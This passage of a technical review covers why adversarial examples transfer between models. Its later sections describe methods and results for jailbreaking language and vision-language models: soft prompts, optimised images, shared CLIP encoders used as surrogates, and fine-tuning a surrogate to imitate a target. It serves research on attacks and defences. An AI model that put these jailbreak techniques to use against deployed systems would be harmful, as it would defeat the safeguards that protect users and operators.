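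On CIFAR-10, Wu and Zhu compared ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers as surrogates, again using a one-step attack. Against a DenseNet target, the success rate fell from 71.6% to 65.8% and then to 40.3% as the surrogate got deeper. Depth mattered less when the target was another ResNet. Attacks from the 44-layer and 56-layer networks succeeded against the 20-layer one 65.4% and 66.2% of the time.

Wu and Zhu advise attackers to avoid deep surrogates but say they don't fully understand why depth matters. Rough loss surfaces, which they blame for poor transfer elsewhere in the paper, could explain it. In a linear classifier, the gradient of each class score is the same at every input, so a single long step wastes little of the allowed perturbation. A deep network's gradient can change a lot over the same distance. But Wu and Zhu didn't measure roughness at each depth or report how often the one-step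 attack fooled the surrogate itself. If it often failed on the eight-layer network, some of the apparent loss of transfer may be due to a weak attack.

### Regularised and unregularised models

Demontis and colleagues compared pairs of models trained with the same learning algorithm on handwritten 8s and 9s. The models in each pair had similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but one had learned a more complex function. Within pairs, the regularisation penalty differed by a factor of 10,000 for linear support vector machines, 100 for those with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and 10 for logistic and ridge classifiers. The neural networks differed only in whether training used weight decay, which penalises large weights. The random forests, used only as targets, were the only models that differed in capacity, with trees limited to eight levels in one version and unlimited in the other.

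In a white-box attack with a Euclidean budget of 1, the more complex model of each pair made more errors. It also had larger input gradients, as the linear formula would predict. The simpler model of each pair was the more successful surrogate on average across the targets, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to smoother, more stable functions. They also found that surrogates whose loss varied less between training sets transferred better. The simpler model remained about as successful when trained on a fifth of the data, so an attacker may not need many examples.

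They ran the experiment ten times with different splits of the data and used a binomial test, which calculates how likely one member of a pair would be to win so many times by chance. For all five algorithms, the p-values were below 0.01 for both vulnerability and transfer. With ten runs, a two-sided test gives a p-value that low only if the same member wins all ten, since nine wins give 0.02. The runs were not fully independent, because each drew on the same collection of digits, but the results were evidently consistent.

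The same pattern appeared in Android malware detectors, where the attack could add up to 30 features to a malicious program but couldn't remove any. The surrogate comparison gave p-values below 0.01 for three algorithms and 0.02 for logistic classifiers and neural networks.

These tests show that regularisation affects transfer for a given algorithm. They provide little evidence about how a neural network's size affects transfer, because the two networks in each pair had the same number of units. They also can't be used to rank different algorithms, because complexity is comparable only between models trained in the same way.

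### Poisoned training data favours a matching surrogate

Demontis and colleagues found that poisoning examples generally did the most damage when the surrogate's complexity matched the target's, so a simple surrogate is not always best for poisoning attacks. They trained targets on 500 digits and added up to 125 poisoning examples, or 20% of the resulting training set. They trained each type of surrogate with both strong and weak regularisation. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception, as they seemed to work better against linear targets whether those targets were strongly or weakly regularised.

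Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss in a poisoning attack is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so a simpler surrogate helps less and gradient alignment matters more. The gradients aligned better when the surrogate and target models had similar regularisation.

The poisoning gradient given earlier suggests one reason. It contains the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and for logistic regression that matrix is

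$$\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L} = C\sum_i z_i\, x_i x_i^\top + I$$

Here $x_i$ are the training inputs, $z_i$ depends on how uncertain the model's prediction is for $x_i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation. When $C$ is very small, the identity dominates and the inverse barely changes the direction of the gradient. When $C$ is large, the training data dominate, and the inverse shrinks the gradient along the directions in which the data vary most. Two models trained on identical data can therefore have poisoning gradients that point in different directions only because they use different values of $C$.

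On the digits, complexity affected the success of every type of surrogate (all p-values were below 0.01), but simpler surrogates weren't always more successful. For support vector machines, surrogates with a more variable loss did better. In a face recognition task with only 300 training images, the difference between simple and complex surrogates wasn't significant for any algorithm (p-values ranged from 0.11 to 0.75). Demontis and colleagues suspect the small training sets were responsible.

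High capacity may even protect a target against poisoning. Random forests were quite robust, and neural networks resisted poisoning examples made on strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit a few strange examples without changing their predictions on other inputs. In the white-box tests, however, weak regularisation made the models easier to poison, so adding parameters and reducing regularisation should not be treated as the same change.

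### Wider networks have more similar gradients

Wang and colleagues studied how input gradients change as networks get wider. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet until the average training loss was below 0.001. For each of five widths, they trained 100 networks that differed only in random seed. They measured $\rho(k_1, k_2)$, the average cosine between the input gradients of networks with widths $k_1$ and $k_2$. They used the gradient of a class score instead of the loss, but found the same trend with the class probability.

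The cosine tended to rise with both widths. A narrow network's gradient was even more similar to a wide network's than to that of another narrow network with the same design. This sounds paradoxical, but it follows if all the networks scatter around one average direction and wider networks stay closer to it:

$$\rho(k_1, k_2) \approx \sqrt{\rho(k_1, k_1)\,\rho(k_2, k_2)}$$

In the averaging model from the previous section, greater width raises the share $c$ of the gradient that lies along the shared direction $u$, without changing $u$. For example, if two narrow networks have an alignment of 0.04 and two wide ones have 0.16, a narrow and a wide network should have an alignment of 0.08.

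Wang and colleagues tested whether the average gradient direction stays the same by averaging the gradients of the 100 networks at each width. Within each architecture, these averages had cosines close to 1 across widths and were also very similar across depths. The gradients of individual networks were far less alike. In a separate test of initial weights, the gradients of pairs of networks had an average cosine of 0.075 when the networks started from different weights and about 0.087 when they started from the same ones.

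Averaging accounts for most of this contrast. If single networks have an alignment of 0.075, the model predicts that the averages of two separate groups of 100 have a cosine of

$$\frac{0.075}{0.075 + 0.925/100} \approx 0.89$$

The high cosines therefore don't mean that individual networks have nearly identical gradients. More surprisingly, the average gradients still agree when the two groups have different widths.

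Untrained networks had cosines near zero, so the similarity must come from training. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, similarity peaked at a width of about 10, then fell before rising again. Wang and colleagues link this to double descent, in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as its capacity grows. Small vision transformers also became more similar with width, but their gradients were more scattered than those of the convolutional networks.

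Among the networks of different widths that Wang and colleagues tested, those whose gradients lay closer to the average direction also had lower loss on test images. The relationship was much the same when they moved closer to the average by combining several networks instead of widening one. This gives some support to Wu and Zhu's idea that accurate models resemble each other, but it is still a correlation. Widening a network or adding more networks may improve accuracy and gradient alignment for separate reasons.

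### Attacks between wide and narrow networks

If wide networks have more typical gradients, they should be better surrogates. Wang and colleagues tested this with one-step sign attacks and measured what fraction of the target's class score remained. Perturbations from wide networks greatly reduced the scores of narrow ones, but those from narrow networks didn't work well against wide ones. They conclude that attacking a large network requires a surrogate of comparable capacity.

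Gradient alignment can explain why wide surrogates do better against a given target, but not why transfer between two networks is stronger in one direction than the other. Under the linear formula, that difference must come from the target, for example from a smaller gradient relative to its class score. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of alignment from that of the target.

The measure also makes wide networks hard to compare with narrow ones. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and its nearest rival has 3. An attack that cuts the first score to 5 doesn't change the answer if the rival stays at 3. So a network with larger gaps between its class scores could lose the same fraction of its score as another network but make fewer errors. On TinyImageNet, some attacks between single networks raised the score of the class they were meant to suppress.

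The average gradient of 100 networks was a much better guide than the gradient of any single network tested. Its advantage over a same-width surrogate also follows from the averaging model. When single networks have an alignment of 0.075 with each other, a perfect estimate of their shared direction has an alignment of $\sqrt{0.075}$, or about 0.27, with a new target. An attacker who can train several networks may therefore gain more by averaging their gradients than by making one of them wider.

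Awad and colleagues found that attacks from small surrogates can also transfer well to much larger targets, from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base and from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, even with ordinary training. In their adversarially trained versions, ViT-Tiny has 5.7 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86.6 million, while EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million and EfficientNet-B7 has 66.7 million. ViT-Tiny has as many layers as ViT-Base but is only a quarter as wide, so the result bears directly on the claim about width. Awad and colleagues used an attack with many steps and a budget of 16, which may work despite a difference in width that would make a single small step fail. Their surrogates were all small and their targets mostly large, so the results don't show whether a large surrogate would have done even better.

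### Reconciling width, depth and regularisation

The results on width and depth would conflict if both were just measures of capacity. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied both in convolutional networks of one to five layers, with the same width in every layer of a network. Wider networks again had more similar gradients, but when depth varied, gradients were most similar between networks with similar numbers of layers.

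That pattern doesn't explain Wu and Zhu's results on MNIST, where a linear surrogate did better than a four-layer one against an eight-layer target (64.4% to 44.8%). If similar depth helped most, the four-layer surrogate should have done better. But the networks in the two studies were quite different, and Euclidean similarity is only a proxy for the effect of a sign attack.

Deeper networks may also be harder to train, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why similarity scores usually varied slightly more between their deeper networks. Poor training could leave a deep network with more quirks of its own, making it a worse surrogate. Skip connections make deep ResNets easier to train, and depth made little difference between Wu and Zhu's ResNets. But the 56-layer ResNet still did very badly against the DenseNet, so ease of training can't be the only factor.

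The results on regularisation are easier to reconcile with those on width, because both make the surrogate depend less on its particular training data or training run. Strong regularisation makes the learned function vary less when the training data change, and greater width makes the gradient vary less between training runs. A very wide network can therefore be a good surrogate for much the same reason as a heavily regularised small one, even though it has far more capacity.

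This would also limit the claim by Charles and colleagues that perturbations from more complex models transfer better. Extra capacity should help only if training doesn't use it to learn quirks that other models lack. The explanation is plausible but untested, because neither Demontis and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied width and regularisation in the same experiment.

The evidence is less clear for targets. Weak regularisation made models more vulnerable, depth barely mattered on MNIST, and width seemed to protect networks under Wang and colleagues' measure. Su and colleagues found that no network more accurate than VGG-16 was also more robust, which suggests that ordinary improvements in accuracy don't bring robustness. A larger target may also differ in architecture, accuracy and distance to its decision boundary, each of which can affect transfer.

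### Size under adversarial training

Adversarial training requires a network to correctly classify all the images close to each training image, which plausibly takes more capacity than classifying the training image alone. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Madry and colleagues (2017) is an early source for the link between capacity and robustness, and Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are more robust.

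Awad and colleagues' ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained with a budget of 2, can be compared within several families. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary images and under a 20-step white-box attack with the same budget.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 22.1 | 67.8% | 36.0% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 | 68.3% | 36.4% |
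| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 | 72.4% | 36.6% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| ResNet152 | 60.4 | 62.2% | 33.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 64.7% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 68.6% | 40.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 54.4 | 67.4% | 40.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 66.5% | 37.7% |

Larger networks were usually more robust, but the benefit sometimes leveled off quickly. ViT-Small, with about four times the parameters of ViT-Tiny, scored 10 points higher. ViT-Large has 14 times the parameters of ViT-Small but scored only 0.6 points higher, and with an attack budget of 4 it was slightly less accurate than ViT-Small. EfficientNetV2-L did worse than the smaller EfficientNetV2-M on both measures. The vision transformers were all trained for the same number of epochs with the same settings, which may not suit the largest ones.

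Parameter count can also be misleading within a family. ViT-Base/32 has 88.2 million parameters, four times as many as ViT-Small/16, but had only 27.5% accuracy under attack. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides the image into. Smaller patches preserve more detail and require more computation, but they barely change the number of parameters.

Larger models also seem more robust to image changes that aren't computed from gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included random perturbations, masks over parts of the image, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in training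 data reduced it by 3.2%. The paper describes data quality, architecture and training objective as more important than scale alone. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on much more data.

These changes are made without a surrogate model, so the result doesn't show that perturbations transfer less well to large models. A large model may classify masked images more easily because it recognises objects from the parts that remain visible. But a perturbation computed from a surrogate's gradient can target patterns that both models rely on.

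### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but attackers may be less likely to meet such targets. Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a company may not deploy a robust model that makes too many mistakes on them.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking. It compared all 30 ImageNet models with ordinary networks of matching architecture. The robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. For networks with exact matches on the smaller datasets, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, both under a maximum-norm budget of 8. These comparisons use published figures, so differences in training other than adversarial training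 may account for some of the gaps.

The average accuracy of the robust ImageNet models on ordinary images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary model improved less over that period, from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to about 14. Architectures and training methods also changed, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from larger models. The benchmark includes no models newer than 2024.

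In Awad and colleagues' table, larger robust models are often more accurate on ordinary images, but ordinary models also improve with size, so larger models don't necessarily lose less accuracy when made robust. The robust ViT gained 12.5 points between its smallest and largest versions. If an ordinary ViT gained 15 points over the same range, the accuracy lost to robustness would have grown by 2.5 points, whereas if it gained 10, the loss would have shrunk by 2.5 points. Measuring how size affects this loss would require ordinary and robust versions of each size trained with otherwise identical methods, and neither Bunzel nor Awad and colleagues make that comparison.

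Even for a network of fixed size, the accuracy lost to adversarial training depends heavily on how the training is done. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two pretrained networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which identify a place by matching a photograph against a collection of others. The table compares standard adversarial training with the paper's method, ARAFT, at the point where each was most robust or first overtook the other. Scores are the percentage of photographs whose top match was correct.

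| Network | ARAFT's best score under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost by ARAFT | Ordinary accuracy lost before standard training did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | 47.3% | 4.6 points | 14.3 points |
| BoQ | 55.3% | 4.7 points | 13.0 points |

Standard training eventually reached higher scores under attack, 56.1% for SuperVLAD and 58.3% for BoQ. But after three epochs of it, SuperVLAD had already lost 9.5 points of ordinary accuracy, about twice the loss with ARAFT at its most robust.

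## Inputs that models share and internal spaces they do not

Every perturbation discussed so far changes the input, which the surrogate and target share. An attacker who has a model's weights can also perturb its internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that input perturbations often work on other models, while perturbations of internal activations usually don't, because each model has its own internal coordinates.

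This distinction was proposed to explain why only some adversarial attacks transfer between models. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and adversarial text transfers between language models. But images that made one vision-language model (a model that accepts both images and text) give harmful answers had almost no effect on other such models.

### Two networks that compute the same function

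The argument starts with a network that works in two stages. A representation map $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into $H$ activations, and a vector of readout weights $w$ turns these into a score:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

An input-space attack replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$. A representation-space attack leaves $x$ alone and adds $\delta$ to $\phi(x)$. Now use any invertible matrix $Q$ to build a second network:

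$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^\top w$$

The new readout cancels the change to the representation, so both networks give every input the same score. An input perturbation therefore has exactly the same effect on both. Adding $\delta$ to the representation, however, changes the first network's score by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second network's by

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

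The perturbation transfers fully only if these two numbers are equal. They are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^\top w = w$, which means that $Q$ leaves the readout unchanged.

The simplest example of such a $Q$ reorders the hidden units. Suppose the first network's score is $3h_1 - h_2$, and the second network stores the same two activations in the opposite order, so its score is $-h_1 + 3h_2$. Lowering the first activation in each network by 1 reduces the first network's score by 3 but raises the second's by 1. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights order their hidden units the same way.

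The earlier linear formula gives the same result. The gradient of the score with respect to the representation is $w$ for one network and $Q^\top w$ for the other, and these can point in quite different directions. To get the input gradient, the chain rule multiplies by the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $\phi$. For the second network that matrix is $Q^{-1}J$, so its input gradient is

$$(Q^{-1}J)^\top Q^\top w = J^\top w$$

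$Q$ has cancelled, and the gradient alignment between the two networks is exactly 1.

### What survives a random rotation

To estimate how much of a representation-space attack would typically transfer, Gupta and colleagues take $Q$ to be a random rotation or reflection. Under a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation for the first network is $\varepsilon w / \|w\|_2$. The transfer ratio is its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

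$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Since $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, $R$ averages zero, and half the time the attack pushes the second network's score the wrong way. The average size of the ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

which is 0.012 when $H = 4{,}096$, a common size for language models.

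The paper's formula shows the average harm falling only as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling $H$ halves the harm, although the paper describes the decline as exponential. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially with $H$. The probability that $|R|$ reaches $t$ is at most $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$, which is below three in a billion for $H = 4{,}096$ and $t = 0.1$.

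A ratio of 0.012 is similar in size to the cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet classifiers, whose adversarial images transferred well. Those averages were consistently positive, however, so a longer perturbation could make up for poor alignment. After a random rotation, a longer perturbation is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

The proof does less to explain why input perturbations transfer. It assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so any input that fools one must fool the other. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary inputs, but that doesn't guarantee that they agree on perturbed ones. Explaining why they often do requires something like the shared features discussed earlier. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, so experiments are needed to determine how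 far their internal coordinates differ.

### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to a chosen wrong class. A perturbation that works on many inputs is called universal. They applied the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

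Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the activations worked on the surrogates but had little effect on the other networks. Some perturbations at layer 1 did transfer, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because representations have not yet diverged much so early in the network.

Larger perturbations of the activations were more effective on the surrogates but transferred no better. Attacking as many as seven networks at once did not improve transfer either. The earlier averaging model predicts this, because networks with unrelated internal coordinates have no shared gradient direction.

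The pixel result needs some caution, because the smallest maximum-norm budget was 0.25. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about eight times the budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale that many CIFAR-10 tests use. The same budget also isn't equivalent for pixels and activations. Still, the activation perturbations misled the networks they were made on, so a lack of strength doesn't explain why they failed on other networks.

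### Learned prompt vectors

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding, a vector of $H$ numbers. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors that an optimiser has adjusted directly. These vectors don't have to match any real token, so nobody could enter them as text. Language models can share text as an input, but a soft prompt exists only in one model's embedding space.

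Gupta and colleagues made soft prompts that led language models to comply with harmful requests, then tried each one on other models with embeddings of the same length. They used eight models in three groups, with $H$ equal to 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120, and attacked each model five times. GPT-4.1-mini rated how harmful and helpful the answers were. The soft prompts hardly ever made another model's answers more harmful. For comparison, the team cites a 2023 text attack by Zou and colleagues, which was made on an open model and raised the equivalent measure by around 24% on commercial models including GPT-4.

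These eight models come from several companies that used different training data, so they differ in more than their coordinates. The soft prompts also varied greatly in strength between attempts, even on the surrogate, and Gupta and colleagues say this variation limits their conclusions about language models.

They therefore tried models with a common origin. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models with different weights. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the target as on the surrogate. They compared the models' activations on 100 passages of text using two similarity measures.

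| Models compared | Average cosine between activations | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | Rare |

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares how each model arranges the passages relative to one another. Let the rows of $A$ and $B$ be the two models' activations for the same passages, and let $K = AA^\top$ and $L = BB^\top$ be the dot products between passages. Then

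$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

If the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, then $B = AQ$ with $QQ^\top = I$. In that case $L = AQQ^\top A^\top = K$, and CKA is exactly 1. CKA therefore can't detect the very change that stops a representation-space attack from transferring, and a value of 0.99 between unrelated models doesn't contradict the proof. The average cosine does detect a rotation, which makes it the more relevant measure here. (The paper's formula also skips the usual step of subtracting each model's mean activation. Without it, a large component common to all passages can push CKA towards 1 by itself.)

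The fine-tuned models probably also behave alike on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of shared coordinates from that of shared behaviour. One could separate them by reordering the internal coordinates of a fine-tuned copy without changing its answers. Soft prompts should then stop transferring to it, while text attacks should still work. Gupta and colleagues mention permuting weights as a possible defence but don't test it.

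### Images that elicit harmful answers

In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called the projector converts these into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them together with the text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models of this kind. They optimised images to make a model give answers that were both harmful and useful to many requests, and used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers.

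The images worked on every model they were made for and had almost no effect on any other, even when the surrogate and target had the same image encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once misled all eight but no others. It also took about as many steps as attacking one, so the extra models evidently did little to constrain the search.

The team then looked for transfer where it should be easiest. They built models from the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and varied one detail of the training. An image scored about 87.5% on the model it was made for, and had these effects on its close relatives:

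| How the target's training differed | Effect of the image on the target |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| Two training stages instead of one | No transfer |

In two-stage training, the projector first trains alone while the language model stays fixed, and then the two train together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this amounts to starting the joint training with different projector weights. They take the result as strong evidence that the link between the encoder and the language model is critical to transfer. When they attacked eight close relatives of a target together, the image scored nearly the maximum on the target. The two-stage model was again the exception, and nothing transferred to it.

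Gupta and colleagues explain these failures by treating an image as a perturbation of the language model's internal representation. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because pixels are an input that all these models share. Gupta and colleagues themselves prove that two vision-language models that computed the same function would share every adversarial image, whatever their internal coordinates. The image attacks can therefore fail to transfer only because the models respond differently to the same unusual image. The projector is a plausible source of the difference. Training teaches it where to map the encoder's output for ordinary pictures, but constrains that mapping much less for pictures unlike them.

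Some of their measurements support this account. When they showed CIFAR-10 images to different vision-language models, no two projectors produced similar vectors. In models built on the same language model, the representations were very similar again by the last layer. The team also bypassed the projector by directly optimising the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks did transfer to other vision-language models. In the abstract, they attribute this success to aligned representations just after the projector, which seems inconsistent with their finding that the vectors there were not similar. A better reading is that the language models respond to a given vector in similar ways, while the projectors turn a given image into different vectors.

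Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models. They developed each attack on two models and tested it on the other 14, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same language model, while the image encoder made little or no difference. This is unsurprising because the models received no images in this test and so acted as ordinary language models.

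Rando and colleagues (2024), whom Gupta and colleagues cite, also found poor transfer between early-fusion models, which handle images and text together from the start instead of joining a separate encoder to a finished language model. This suggests that the projector doesn't fully explain the failure. Gupta and colleagues suspect that image representations also differ between early-fusion models, but they studied only the three-part design.

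Another possible explanation, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. They roughly estimate that a short text attack can take about $10^{100}$ forms and a 512-by-512 image about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$, so there may be a huge number of images that mislead only the models under attack. Adversarial images do transfer between image classifiers, which also have very large input spaces, so a large input space alone doesn't prevent transfer. But attacks on classifiers are usually limited to small perturbations, and most succeed if they cause any wrong answer. Targeted attacks transferred poorly between the classifiers Liu and colleagues tested, and making a model write a useful answer to a harmful request is a much more specific goal than making it choose one label out of 1,000.

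### Easier goals and shared encoders

Other researchers have reported images that do transfer between vision-language models, for example in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* by Hu and colleagues (2025). According to Gupta and colleagues, attacks like this one are targeted, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would override a model's training for any request. The two results are therefore compatible. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear whether this difference determines transfer, because successful attacks also differ in other ways, such as changing the visible content of the picture or seeking toxic language instead of compliance.

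Reported transfer also depends on how researchers count success. Niu and colleagues (2024) reported images that transferred to several vision-language models, using a set of harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues also used. They counted any answer that didn't open with a standard refusal as a success, so nonsense could count. They also didn't report how often the targets complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one target the request from a published example without the image, it produced almost the same harmful answer. Like Szegedy and colleagues' heavily regularised classifier, this target was already failing without the attack.

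Shared parts can make transfer much easier. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) found that targeted attacks transferred well between two models that answer questions about pictures, and attributed this to both using the image network ResNet-152. Many newer models use an image encoder from the CLIP family. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have the same CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, and uses that encoder as its surrogate. An attacker who does this has white-box access to part of the target, even without the rest of its weights.

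*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies altered images that lead AI agents to exceed a price limit, gives a rough idea of how much the encoder matters. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% with the related EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. Against GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public, two surrogates used separately succeeded 13% and 16% of the time. Using them together raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. The paper rounds these figures and presents them as indicative, but they suggest that a substantial part of the attack's success depends on features specific to CLIP.

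Attacks on encoders can also be universal, in the sense that a single perturbation works on many images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes such perturbations and claims that they transfer across datasets, models and tasks. Universality alone therefore doesn't seem to prevent transfer, although disrupting many images with one perturbation is a simpler task than using one image to produce harmful answers to many requests.

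This is still in tension with the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that a shared encoder gave no benefit. The part of the model each attack targets may explain the difference. An attack on the encoder alone makes the encoder represent one image like another, and every projector has been trained to pass differences between images on to its language model. An attack on the whole system can instead exploit how one projector handles an unusual encoder output, which another model's projector may handle differently. Comparing the two kinds of attack on the same models, with the same goal, would test this explanation.

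### Similar representations and shared text attacks

Text attacks transfer between some language models but not others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether the similarity of two models' representations can predict whether attacks transfer between them. They gave the same 10,329 adversarial texts to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each text from each model and had a language model score every answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fulfilled the harmful request.

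Their measure of similarity uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they find the 100 others with the closest activations, first in one model and then in the other. If $G$ and $G'$ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Two unrelated arrangements would share about one neighbour in 100, for a score of about 0.005. Rotating a model's representation doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't change this score. That's an advantage for text attacks, because text enters through an input that the models share, and rotating the internal coordinates doesn't affect whether an attack works. But it would make the score a poor guide for soft prompts.

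Angell and colleagues measured transfer by testing how well an attack's average score on one model, the surrogate, predicted its success on another, the target. An attack succeeded if at least one answer scored 0.5 or more. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeds on the target had a higher average score on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that fails. An area of 0.5 would mean the prediction was no better than chance. The area was never low for pairs of models with high similarity, but it varied widely for pairs with low similarity. The relationship between similarity and area was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

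This shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, but not that attacks transfer between them at a high rate. The area would be close to 1 even if most attacks failed to transfer, as long as the few texts that worked on the target were the strongest on the surrogate. The 380 pairs also provide only 190 distinct comparisons, because they count each pair of models twice, once in each direction, and both measures are the same in either direction. Models from one family often share training data and methods too, which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same attacks.

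To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made the models in three cross-family pairs more similar. In each pair, they fine-tuned the surrogate to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests, without using any of its answers to harmful ones. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of 100 neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

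Attacks that were strong on the surrogate then succeeded more often on the target in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of texts and for new attacks made with access to the surrogate's weights. This result is better evidence than the correlation because only the surrogate changed.

It doesn't quite show that similar representations were the cause, though. Imitation also makes a surrogate's answers more like the target's, and this might be the cause instead. The researchers also measured transfer only for attacks that were strong on the surrogate, and fine-tuning can change which attacks those are. If fine-tuning made a surrogate harder to mislead, only the most powerful texts would remain in the test, and these might work better on any model. Fine-tuning a surrogate to imitate a third model would be a useful control.

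Two findings further weaken the link between similarity and transfer. Similarity jumped early in fine-tuning and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. Imitation within a model family also barely changed similarity, possibly because those models were already so alike.

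### Weight updates

The coordinates of the weight gradient are also specific to each network. If two networks order their hidden units differently, the same entry in their weight vectors refers to different connections. A weight update that teaches one network a new behaviour would therefore usually have an arbitrary effect on the other, even if they have the same architecture.

Networks that start from the same weights have common coordinates, at least until training moves them apart. Suppose a teacher and a student both start at weights $w_0$, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, its outputs change by about $J_w(x)\Delta$, where $J_w(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student now trains to match the teacher's outputs, with a squared loss, its first step is proportional to

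$$s = \sum_x J_w(x)^\top J_w(x)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \sum_x \|J_w(x)\Delta\|_2^2 \ge 0$$

To first order, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If $\Delta$ was a small step along the gradient of some trait, the student's step won't weaken that trait and will generally strengthen it, even if the training inputs seem unrelated to it. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different initial weights, because its derivatives are different.

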